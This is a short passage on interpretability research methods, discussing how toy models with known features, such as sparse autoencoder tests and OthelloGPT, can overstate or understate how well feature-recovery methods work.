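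Narrow, clean data can make a method look better than it is. In the Top-K result, recovery fell by more than half when some features became more common than others. Earlier artificial tests also tended to use about twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many, which makes recovery harder. Models trained on games have similar problems. OthelloGPT treats identical boards alike when trained on random games but not when trained on championship games, and the goal in Bloom's obstacle task never moves.

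If a method fails on a simple model with known features, researchers need a good explanation for the failure before they rely on the method elsewhere. Success on such a model is weaker evidence than failure. But failure can also mislead, because the artificial features in the SAE test had random directions and occurred independently, while features in real networks may be related in ways that make them easier or harder to find. Researchers can make toy data more realistic while keeping the ground truth, as they already do with human chess games and mixtures of Othello rules.
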